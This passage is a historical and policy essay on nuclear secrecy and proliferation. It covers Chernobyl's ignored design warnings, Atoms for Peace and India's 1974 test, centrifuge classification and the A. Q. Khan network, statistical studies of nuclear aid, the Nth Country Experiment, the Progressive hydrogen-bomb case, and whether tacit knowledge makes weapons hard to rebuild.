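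Soviet specialists had seen both problems before. In November 1975 an RBMK near Leningrad suffered a partial meltdown after its operators restarted it with few rods inserted. An investigation showed that the reactor was difficult to control in this state. Designers made limited changes, but the staff at Chernobyl did not learn what had caused the accident. In late 1983 engineers starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina, in Lithuania, measured the increase in power caused by the rods. The design institute wrote to other RBMK plants about the effect and proposed changing the rods and limiting how many could be withdrawn. By April 1986 nobody had altered the rods at Chernobyl or added the limits to its operating instructions. Specialists apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

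The operators had a rule about keeping enough absorbing rods in the reactor, and they broke it. Their instructions presented the rule mainly as a way to keep power evenly distributed. The instructions did not explain that with too few rods inserted, the emergency shutdown itself could become dangerous, so the operators had no way to judge the danger of breaking the rule.

In August 1986 Soviet officials told a meeting in Vienna that violations by the operators were the main cause of the Chernobyl accident. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, largely accepted this account in a report the following month. The group revised its view in a 1992 report, INSAG-7, after Soviet investigators had supplied more information. The new report gave much more weight to the design of the reactor and its control rods, and to a lack of concern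 for safety throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. It also found that some supposed violations, such as running the reactor at low power for a long time, had not been against the rules. INSAG-7 still criticised the operators for continuing the test after conditions had changed. For six years the official account had focused on the operators' conduct rather than on the organisations that had known about the design faults.

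The designers did send a warning about the Ignalina result, so secrecy alone does not explain the failure to act on it. A similar failure had happened in the United States. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the cooling water. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer warned their colleagues that this could damage another reactor, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open in March 1979 and part of the core melted. American utilities then set up an organisation to share operating experience. Soviet secrecy also removed a further safeguard, because outside scientists and journalists could not press the industry to fix faults they did not know about.

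### Warnings after Chernobyl and the rules that followed

The authorities took about 36 hours to begin evacuating Pripyat, the neighbouring city of some 49,000 people. Other governments had no warning. On 28 April workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactor, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a brief announcement.

For many families the most valuable advice would have been to stop giving children fresh milk. Cows had eaten grass contaminated with iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid. Half of the iodine decays every eight days, so avoiding milk for a few weeks would have prevented much of the exposure. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people who had been children or teenagers in the most affected parts of Belarus, Ukraine and Russia. The United Nations committee on radiation attributes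 a large share of them to contaminated milk. Few of the patients had died, because doctors can usually treat the disease.

Poland had also received no warning, but its monitoring stations detected the cloud. From 29 April it restricted fresh milk and gave protective iodine to more than ten million children, which shows how quickly a government could act once it knew of the danger. Comparing Poland's cancer rates with those of the worst-hit Soviet regions cannot show how much these measures helped, because Poland received much less fallout.

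In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It obliges a country to notify others immediately, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, of an accident whose radioactive release could affect them. The country must report when and where the accident happened and any information it has that could help limit the harm. The rule would have helped Sweden and Poland in 1986, but not Chernobyl's operators, because it requires countries to report accidents and not design faults.

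Plant operators addressed that gap in 1989 by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators, through which they exchange incident reports and inspect one another's plants. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety went further by requiring member countries to report on the safety of their civilian plants and answer other members' questions. Engineers had known about the problem with the RBMK's control rods since 1983, but the Soviet industry changed the rods in its remaining RBMKs only after the whole world knew about the disaster. It also made their shutdown systems faster and reduced the effect of steam on their power.

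### The Openness Initiative of 1993

On 7 December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the American Secretary of Energy, began releasing large amounts of secret information about the country's nuclear programme. Over the next few years her department published a complete list of American nuclear tests, the size of the stocks of weapons-grade plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and most of its secret research on laser fusion. Wilson notes that the list included tests the government had never announced, about a fifth of the total.

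The department also confirmed that government doctors and scientists had carried out radiation experiments on people. Between 1945 and 1947 they had injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains it. In a 1947 memorandum, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered officials to keep documents about human experiments secret if they might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits, a rule that protected the commission rather than the country. After an advisory committee found records of several thousand government-sponsored experiments, President Clinton apologised in 1995. The next year the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people it had injected.

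Wellerstein nevertheless judges that the initiative had little lasting effect. Decades after the Cold War, he writes, he is most struck that "so little has changed". Wilson agrees that officials soon reasserted secrecy, citing the need to stop other countries from getting the bomb. A reviewer for the Federation of American Scientists who was peripherally involved in the initiative thinks Wellerstein understates its importance, and calls it the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report. But he concedes that O'Leary's successors behaved more like her predecessors, and that facts like those she released now seem to have less influence on politics than ever.

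The reviewer also says that nobody could reverse O'Leary's disclosures, which is true of facts people had already learned, but the government could still withdraw documents. The National Security Archive found that officials had reclassified some of the papers on Marshall Islands nuclear tests that the Energy Department released in the 1990s. A large online collection about the tests also disappeared in 2013.

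The small political effect counts against the argument that informed citizens make better decisions about nuclear weapons. The radiation experiments are a weak test of this, because they had ended long before and left little to decide beyond apologies, payments and rules for research. It is harder for advocates of openness to explain why the figures on plutonium and uranium did not change much, because those stocks still existed and the government still had choices to make about them.

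## Atoms for Peace and the spread of the centrifuge

On 8 December 1953, seven years after Congress made most nuclear knowledge secret, President Eisenhower offered to share some of it with the world. The offer grew out of Operation Candor, a plan to tell Americans frankly about the danger of nuclear war. Eisenhower found the early drafts too bleak and wanted to add something hopeful. In *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953), his address to the United Nations General Assembly, he predicted that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually learn what the nuclear powers knew. He proposed that those powers give uranium and other materials to a new international agency. The agency could then share them with other countries for peaceful uses such as agriculture (Department of Energy, *December 1953*, 1993).

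Congress changed the law in 1954 to let the United States share nuclear information, materials and equipment with countries that promised not to use them for weapons. In August 1955 scientists from 73 countries met in Geneva for the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, which received more than a thousand papers. The Americans displayed a small working reactor. American and French chemists described how to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, a process called reprocessing that the censors had kept out of the Smyth Report ten years earlier. Methods of enriching uranium stayed secret.

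The United States also trained foreign scientists at its national laboratories and helped more than two dozen countries, including Iran, to get research reactors, which are small and produce neutrons for experiments and training rather than electricity. The Soviet Union soon made similar offers to its own allies. Both governments knew that this help could make it easier for other countries to build bombs. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had concluded in 1946 that bombs and nuclear power need largely the same industry, and in 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that Eisenhower's plan would spread the material for bombs.

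### India's path to the 1974 test

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic energy programme, was president of the Geneva conference. He wanted nuclear power for India and took help from several countries. Britain supplied the fuel for India's first research reactor, which started in 1956. Canada built a much larger one at Trombay, near Bombay, which started in 1960, and the United States sold India the heavy water for use as its moderator. India promised to use the larger reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not provide for inspections. More than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained at American nuclear sites between 1955 and 1974.

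The Canadian reactor was well suited to making plutonium. Indian engineers built a plant beside it to extract the plutonium. They used the method chemists had described in Geneva and had some design help from an American company. The plant opened in 1964. That October, China, which had defeated India in a border war two years earlier, tested its first bomb.

By then India had, or would soon have, what Groves's censors had considered hardest to get, yet it did not test a device for almost ten years. Most of the delay was political. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri allowed only preliminary studies of a nuclear explosion. Both he and Bhabha died in January 1966, and Bhabha's successor opposed a bomb. Indira Gandhi approved a test in 1972, and on 18 May 1974 Indian scientists set off a device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the Canadian reactor.

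Gandhi's government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said that India had kept its promise. The claim was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States had spent years publicising its own plans to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosives. Canada rejected the claim and ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

India received information, training, equipment and materials together, so we cannot tell from its history how much each contributed. The published chemistry of plutonium extraction must have saved its engineers some work. But they also needed irradiated fuel to extract the plutonium from, and the reactor and heavy water allowed them to produce that fuel.

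### Why Washington wanted the centrifuge classified

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a cylinder. The heavier uranium-238 tends to move towards the wall and the lighter uranium-235 stays nearer the middle, much as a dairy separator divides cream from milk. One machine changes the mixture only slightly, so a plant passes the gas through many connected machines, called a cascade. The same plant can produce fuel for power stations or, by enriching the uranium further, material for bombs. A centrifuge plant needs far less space and electricity than a gaseous diffusion plant like the one at Oak Ridge, which makes it cheaper and much easier to hide.

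The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but abandoned them because they kept breaking. After the war, the Soviet Union had captured German and Austrian specialists work on the problem, including Gernot Zippe, an Austrian. According to the National Security Archive (2012), which published the American documents on the subject, Zippe helped develop a machine that was far simpler than anything in the United States or Germany and ran reliably. The Soviet authorities released him in 1956. American intelligence learned of him from interviews with returning prisoners, and in early 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington, where he told officials about the Soviet work. From 1958 to 1960, he rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia.

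Zippe's success worried the commission, because centrifuge research in West Germany and the Netherlands was not secret. Engineers there wanted to make reactor fuel without depending on American supplies. Brazil had already bought some early German machines, and the commission's director of classification feared that an unfriendly country such as China might one day buy good ones on the open market. Another official, Algie Wells, estimated that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop the technology. In 1960 the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, which ran Oak Ridge for the commission, reported that a small secret plant able to supply a few bombs "would not be too difficult to build". It thought that even a country with little industry could build one in about eight years, but would need help from a more advanced country.

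Wells pointed out that American secrecy could do little while the Germans published, so the commission's staff recommended asking other governments to classify the work too. The State Department was unsure. Its adviser on atomic energy thought the West Germans might refuse, because secret research on uranium could make their neighbours suspect a weapons programme. Classifying the work through the European atomic energy community would have meant sharing it with France, whose security the Americans did not trust. The commission's staff also recognised that secrecy could protect only the newest improvements, and recommended controls on centrifuge exports and the uranium trade. Later in 1960 the West German, Dutch and British governments agreed to classify their centrifuge research.

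The commission then paid Union Carbide to find out how hard it was to build centrifuges. According to research by Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), cited by the National Security Archive, a team of no more than 15 people took 15 months to master the machine, make all its parts and run a working cascade. That was close to the limit in Groves's 1945 rule, which allowed publication of what a small team could rediscover, although this team started with Zippe's results and had an industrial company behind it. By 1960 officials were applying a stricter rule, presumably because they now worried about small countries as well as the Soviet Union.

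### What A. Q. Khan took and what he sold

West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they founded their joint company, Urenco, the following year. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined one of its Dutch contractors in 1972. In 1974 his employers had him translate secret German documents on a new centrifuge, although he was not cleared to see them. India's nuclear test that May alarmed Pakistan, and Khan wrote to its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. Dutch officials grew suspicious of Khan, and his employers moved him to less sensitive work. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied designs and the names of companies that made the parts.

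The suppliers' names may have been nearly as useful to Pakistan as the drawings, because it could not make many of the components itself. Its agents bought them from companies in Europe and elsewhere, often as ordinary industrial goods that export laws did not cover. Within a few years Pakistan had the beginnings of an enrichment plant at Kahuta. The National Security Archive describes American attempts to stop the programme as half-hearted, because the United States put other Cold War aims first.

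China also helped Pakistan. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, reports that between 1981 and 1986 China provided highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design, and that Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant worked. Pakistan therefore had help from experienced people as well as stolen documents. It assembled its first weapon in about 1990, by Kroenig's account, and tested several in 1998.

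From 1987 Khan and a network of foreign businessmen sold the technology to three more countries, with very different results:

- **Iran** bought drawings and parts, and kept its centrifuge programme largely secret until 2002. It went on to build large enrichment plants. In June 2025 Israel and the United States used force against its nuclear programme, as the Belfer Center (2025) notes.
- **Libya** ordered almost everything it would need, including centrifuges, parts for thousands more and a bomb design. In October 2003 American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying some of the parts, and in December Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme. Libya had not enriched any uranium. Most of the equipment went to the United States, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.
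- **North Korea** got drawings and sample machines. It did not need them for its first bomb, tested in 2006, which used plutonium from its own reactor, but in 2010 it showed American visitors an enrichment plant.

Kroenig notes that many people suspect Pakistan also gave Iran and North Korea a bomb design, but he found no firm evidence.

Libya bought the most complete package but achieved less with it than Iran or North Korea, which had more engineers, more industry and leaders who persisted for decades. Libya's case shows that a country without experts can spend years and a great deal of money on designs and parts and make little progress. It does not show that they are useless to such a country, since the purchases might have produced something eventually if the programme had continued.

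### What the statistical studies measure

Political scientists have compared many countries over several decades to find out whether nuclear help leads to nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, concluded that it does, even when the help is peaceful. Kroenig found a large effect for the most dangerous kinds of help. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found no clear effect from building nuclear power stations. These results conflict less than they seem to, because each author counted something different.

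| Study | What it counts as help | What it tries to explain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | More than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries, 1950–2000 | Starting a weapons programme; getting a bomb | Both more likely, especially where a country faces security threats |
| Kroenig | Help with bomb design, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or plants to make it, 1945–2000 | Getting a bomb | About eight times the risk in any given year |
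| Miller | Power reactors in operation or under construction, from 1954 | Starting a weapons programme; getting a bomb | No significant effect on either |

Fuhrmann counts research reactors and the training of scientists as nuclear assistance, and he argues that no form of assistance is "proliferation-proof". In his view, civilian help gives a country trained people and a nuclear bureaucracy, which make a weapons programme look cheaper and more achievable when a threat appears. India is one of his two case studies. The number of agreements is a rough measure of civilian help. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor.

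A further problem is that a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian agreements. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*, challenged Fuhrmann's conclusions in the journal that had published them. Kroenig joined this criticism even though people often cite him and Fuhrmann together as having shown that nuclear aid spreads the bomb. His definition of sensitive aid leaves out scientific exchanges, research reactors and power reactors, which make up most of what Eisenhower's policy provided.

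Kroenig used yearly records for 156 countries to estimate the risk that a country without a bomb would get one in a given year. He controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. Sensitive aid raised the risk by 711 percent overall, and by 338 percent among countries that already had weapons programmes. When he compared recipients with otherwise similar countries that had received no such aid, the increase was more than 1,200 percent.

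Those percentages look more precise than they are. Only nine countries got nuclear weapons in the period, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive aid first. The standard error Kroenig reports for his main estimate implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about twice the risk to 28 times. A Pacific Affairs review of his later book objects that there are few cases to begin with and that his definitions leave even fewer. His results still held when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time. But suppliers may have chosen to help countries that were determined to succeed anyway, and that is harder to rule out. France helped Israel because both governments wanted Israel to have the option of a bomb, and controlling for wealth or trade doesn't account for that. Limiting the comparison to countries with weapons programmes helps address this problem, and it cuts the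 estimated effect by more than half.

Miller also had few cases. In his raw figures, a country with a power reactor working or under construction had a 0.51 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, against 0.20 percent for other countries. Those rates amount to about four programmes in the first group and eleven in the second. Once he allowed for wealth and industry, the odds were only 40 percent higher for countries with reactors, a difference that could easily be chance. Having a substantial industry multiplied the odds by about seven. Among countries that tried for a bomb, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without.

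Miller acknowledges that a moderate effect could go undetected in so few cases. His individual cases are better evidence against the older fear that power stations lead to bombs. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had nuclear energy programmes but never seriously tried to build nuclear weapons. Only Argentina had a working power reactor before it started a weapons programme, and historians dispute whether it ever meant to build a bomb.

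Miller argues that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build. Foreign suppliers and inspectors visit the sites, which gives intelligence agencies more to watch. He examined 60 declassified American assessments of countries seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated 15 percent of the programmes in countries with power reactors built or under construction, and 52 percent of the others. Their assessments of countries with power reactors were not much more accurate overall, though, because they overestimated those programmes far more often. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that any such programme would depend on a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq then secretly pursued enrichment without a power reactor.

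None of these studies contradicts the usual account of India. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, a kind of help that Miller deliberately leaves out and Kroenig does not count as sensitive. India is not on Kroenig's list of aid recipients. Fuhrmann's broader measure covers that kind of help but mixes it with agreements that delivered very little.

### Could most countries build a centrifuge by themselves?

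Kemp thinks the argument over assistance is becoming outdated. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British studies. It concludes that nearly every state could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any materials that export controls could stop. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources. The machine had stayed the same while the countries' engineering improved. MIT News' *3 Questions Scott Kemp Rethinking Nuclear Security Efforts* reports that he found existing controls would not have stopped these earlier programmes.

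If Kemp is right, governments that want to prevent proliferation should pay less attention to technology and more to why countries want bombs. They could offer those countries alliances, settle regional disputes or make nuclear weapons less prestigious. He thinks better intelligence cannot replace this work, because small centrifuge plants are hard to find.

*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* presents contrary evidence. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. Kroenig reports that Iraq spent billions of dollars between 1981 and 1991 trying to enrich uranium by several methods, including centrifuges, and failed. Supply controls are meant to stop these countries, so their difficulties matter more than the successes of industrial countries with no interest in a bomb.

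Kemp could answer that these governments bought centrifuges because buying was quicker, and that they often wanted a more advanced machine than they needed. Neither side can prove what Pakistan would have managed without Khan's documents. But even if a country could eventually build centrifuges on its own, a delay of a few years may be enough for a government to fall or a threat to fade. Miller makes this point about sanctions, which he thinks are useful partly because they cause delay.

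There is also evidence, independent of Kemp's claim about centrifuges, that motives matter. Japan, Sweden and West Germany had the industry to build a bomb but did not. India had plutonium for years before its leaders decided to test. Kroenig argues that supply matters most, but he still finds that countries with a serious rival are more likely to get the bomb and that countries allied to a nuclear power are less likely to. Neither result holds in all his models.

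### What information added, and what suppliers got in return

Most countries in this history received equipment or technical help along with information. India got a reactor, Pakistan got imported parts and China got technicians, and documents could not have replaced any of these. All twelve recipients on Kroenig's list got help with plants for making bomb material, and none received only a design, so the large effect he found cannot show how much a design alone helps.

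The nearest thing to a separate estimate is a 1964 Union Carbide study, which the National Security Archive published with many deletions. In it, the company revised its forecasts and compared countries with and without some technical knowledge of American centrifuge work. It expected a highly industrial country to need eight years to build a plant without that knowledge and five with it, and a less industrial country to need about nine and seven. A country with almost no industry could not build one alone, but might in about nine years with the knowledge, foreign advisers and imported equipment. These were engineers' guesses, made before any country had secretly built such a plant. They suggest that information would save two or three years for countries that could use it, and would do little for the rest unless someone also sent people and machines.

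Suppliers at first got only weak controls in return for their help. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 to promote nuclear power and discourage the spread of weapons, as Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower* describes. It never became the large store of donated uranium that Eisenhower had imagined, but it developed safeguards, a system of inspections and accounts to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, though India refused to join. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted these inspections, and in return the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

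India's test led the main exporting countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agree on common rules. In 1978 the United States stopped nuclear exports to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their facilities, including those they had built themselves. The group adopted the same condition in 1992. Miller argues that the fear of proliferation helped make power programmes less dangerous, because it led governments to attach such conditions.

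Those conditions worked because the customers continued to depend on their suppliers. In the late 1940s Sweden planned a power programme that would also produce plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s reactors running on American enriched uranium had become cheaper, partly because the United States kept the price of the fuel low, and the fuel came with inspections. Sweden dropped its weapons plans, although it had other reasons as well. In 1977 most officials at a meeting in Taiwan thought they had to accept American demands over their nuclear research, because nuclear plants would soon supply half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced the same pressure. The United States did not always use this power, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when other interests seemed more urgent.

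A supplier can threaten to stop sending fuel, but it cannot take back a published paper or what a trainee has learned. The chemists who described plutonium extraction in Geneva received no promises about how readers would use the information, and Canada could not undo what India had learned about running a reactor. Countries accepted inspections in exchange for fuel and equipment, so a government that shared only information would have gained much less control over what others did with it.

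## Bomb designs from public sources: the Nth Country Experiment and the Progressive case

In the 1960s the American government ran a paper exercise to find out how far someone could get in designing a nuclear bomb with only published information, without the equipment and advisers that usually came with it.

### Three physicists at Livermore

In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without using any secrets. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The project's name, the Nth Country Experiment, came from intelligence analysts, who worried about an unknown number of other nuclear powers once France had become the fourth. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted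 to know what "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could achieve with unclassified technology.

The National Security Archive published the surviving documents in 2025. The physicists could read anything unclassified, including two decades of literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors, and could use the laboratory's computers. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, because the managers feared that "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" would show the physicists when they were right. The physicists also needed security clearances, since the law made anything they invented secret.

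The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It took almost three years and about three person-years of effort, ending in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test". Over the following months Dobson and Selden toured government agencies, presenting their work in the style of a television news programme. They did not learn whether the design would have worked until after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

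The experiment was strong evidence that able newcomers could produce a credible design from public sources. But Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their report listed possible security leaks they had noticed there and in print. On the other hand, they chose the harder of the two wartime types of bomb, partly because it was a more appealing problem. Two reviewers at Livermore pointed out that a government in a hurry might care less about how appealing the problem was. Officials have removed the bibliography and the main conclusions from the released report, so outsiders cannot check which publications mattered most.

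The physicists built nothing and did not have to obtain fissile material. A colleague estimated that a reactor and processing plants for the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff. He considered this the main expense of the weapon. The country would also need explosives plants and workshops. The experiment therefore tested how far a designer could get with written knowledge, but not whether the designer's country could make the bomb. Dobson and Selden also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without test explosions.

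Students later attempted similar designs with much less supervision. The best known is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate in the mid-1970s. In a review of Wellerstein's history for Inference, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein reports that Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, saw Phillips's design and dismissed it as worthless. Newspaper readers could not judge the design themselves, because the people qualified to assess it could not publish their reasons.

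### The Progressive's hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article on how hydrogen bombs work for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. *To the Grave* (Roebke, 2021) describes how Morland pieced it together from encyclopedia articles and conversations with physicists. On 27 February the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. The department replied that much of the text was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

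The government relied on the rule that Restricted Data is secret from the start, or "born classified". The lawyer Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that the government did not have to show that anyone had leaked or stolen the information. It only had to show that the article fit the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data and that the publisher had reason to believe the article would harm the United States or help a foreign country. The rule had already affected private inventors. In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner applied for patents on laser fusion and learned that the government considered his ideas classified.

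Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), he accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country develop one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". Bethe had testified for the government that the public literature did not reveal the design. A defence expert, whose affidavit appears in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, replied that someone with "an unexceptional knowledge of physics" could work out the principles from public information. Morland writes in his introduction to *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* that Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore, became the defence's star witness.

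Only five countries had hydrogen bombs 26 years after the first American one, and Warren inferred from this that the secret was hard to discover. This was weak evidence, because the number could simply reflect how few countries had fission bombs to start from. By 1979 only six countries had exploded a nuclear device of any kind, and five of them had gone on to the hydrogen bomb. The sixth, India, had tested only once.

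The judge's main argument was that wrongly stopping the article would damage free speech in a way a later court could correct, whereas wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. The comparison is reasonable, but he did not estimate how likely the article was to contribute to a war. Without such an estimate, the same argument could justify suppressing almost anything connected with nuclear weapons.

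Warren also saw "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate policy. Smyth had drawn much the same line in 1945 when he left out facts that would help bomb builders but not citizens. But Morland and Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, wanted to show that the secrecy system did not work, and they could not have done so without the technical details. Voters can judge arms policy without those details, but they will find it harder to judge secrecy if nobody may test it.

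### Why the government dropped the case

The defendants soon had more evidence that the information was already public. Dimitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a report on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake. In a talk broadcast by MPR (1979), Knoll said the librarian had recognised Rotow instantly because he was not a foreigner. Knoll wrote in *Wrestling with Leviathan* that the government admitted it had "mistakenly" declassified scores of documents.

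The government conceded that one of the library's reports contained the ideas it had called the essential secret. Warren still refused to lift the injunction in June. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had seen the reports, and he ruled that an official mistake did not legally put their contents in the public domain. He dismissed recent newspaper and magazine articles on the subject as speculation.

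An appeals court heard the case on 13 September. Three days later a small Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, that described much the same ideas as Morland's article. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* lists the case among the few in which an American court stopped a story before publication. No higher court decided whether the injunction was constitutional, whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret, or whether it can ban someone from combining facts that are already public. The definition of Restricted Data is still law, so people who propose classifying AI research could copy the statute, though they would have no appeals court ruling to rely on.

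### How an objection can confirm a guess

The lawsuit "backfired", as MacKenzie wrote in *Knowing Machines*, because it drew attention to the article and in effect officially confirmed some of Morland's guesses. To justify the injunction, Warren had to find that the article was accurate, and he published that finding.

A simple calculation shows how much a reader can learn from an objection. Suppose a reader thinks an article has a 20 percent chance of being right, and expects the government to sue over 90 percent of correct articles but only 10 percent of wrong ones. After a lawsuit, the chance that the article is right becomes

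(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

These numbers are invented, but the effect occurs whenever officials object more often to correct guesses than to wrong ones. The Atomic Energy Commission's old policy of saying "no comment" to everything avoided this, as did Livermore's rule about written messages. But a government that never objects cannot stop an article that really is dangerous.

A writer's reputation can also provide confirmation. Bernstein recalls in Inference that in 1950 the commission had several thousand copies of *Scientific American* destroyed because they contained an article by Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe was scrupulous about secrets, but the commission thought that the mere fact that someone of his standing was writing on the subject was revealing. The French hydrogen bomb programme shows how much confirmation can help. According to Pierre Billaud, one of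 its leading figures, a French engineer had the right idea in 1967, but his colleagues did not pursue it seriously until a British official indicated that it was correct. France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, because making them depends on tacit knowledge. If written knowledge were enough, they reasoned, a country with fissile material and a good description could build a bomb quickly and copy an earlier one exactly. If it were not, each newcomer would have to rebuild the skills by trial and error. That could take about as long as the first time, and even a deliberate copy would come out somewhat different. Their main evidence came from the history of national programmes, summarised here from MacKenzie:

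| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | What its bomb designers started with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 | No earlier programme |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 | A stolen description of the Nagasaki bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 | Apparently their own design |
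| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 1967 | Some Soviet data, but no detailed design |

All the later programmes took longer than the Manhattan Project to reach a first atomic test, including the Soviet and British programmes, which set out to copy its bomb. When Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Gordin, quoted by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, observes that even with American details, Soviet engineers had to measure the properties of their own solder, washers and glues. Britain had more than twenty veterans of Los Alamos, who helped write a manual from memory, but it still took five years and its bomb differed from the original. Sticky tape helped hold the British bomb together, according to MacKenzie's 1997 essay *Wasting Assets* in the London Review of Books.

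Interviews with American designers supported the argument. One had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Pakistan reportedly needed several years to master the design it received from China. Iraq employed up to 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, searched all the available literature and bought much of its equipment from Western companies. When the Gulf War stopped its programme in 1991, it had worked for more than a decade without producing a bomb. Lack of skill was not the only cause, because Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and left the country dependent on uranium enrichment.

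MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged several weaknesses in their evidence. One is that the dates in their table cover both producing fissile material and designing the bomb, so they do not show how long either took. The Nth Country Experiment, in which three young physicists at Livermore produced a design with the help of computers and post-war literature, suggests that design on paper can be quick. In May 1942 Oppenheimer guessed that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. MacKenzie cites this as an underestimate, since Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff three years later. But given the Livermore result, Oppenheimer may have been less wrong about the theory than about the engineering.

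Every foreign programme MacKenzie and Spinardi could check also seems to have succeeded in its first test, which is surprising if missing skills often ruin a bomb. A later counterexample is North Korea's first test, in 2006, which yielded less than one kiloton. Many of the American designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed opposed a ban on testing, which gave them a reason to stress experience. However, the minority who supported a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

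The interviews are weakest as evidence about crude bombs, because nearly all the designers had worked on compact, sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that people who had obtained fissile material could make a crude bomb with ordinary equipment. Edward Teller called this a myth, and Taylor later signed a more cautious assessment. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, accepted that their research did not rule out a crude bomb made by people willing to take short cuts. They thought South Africa had partly done this.

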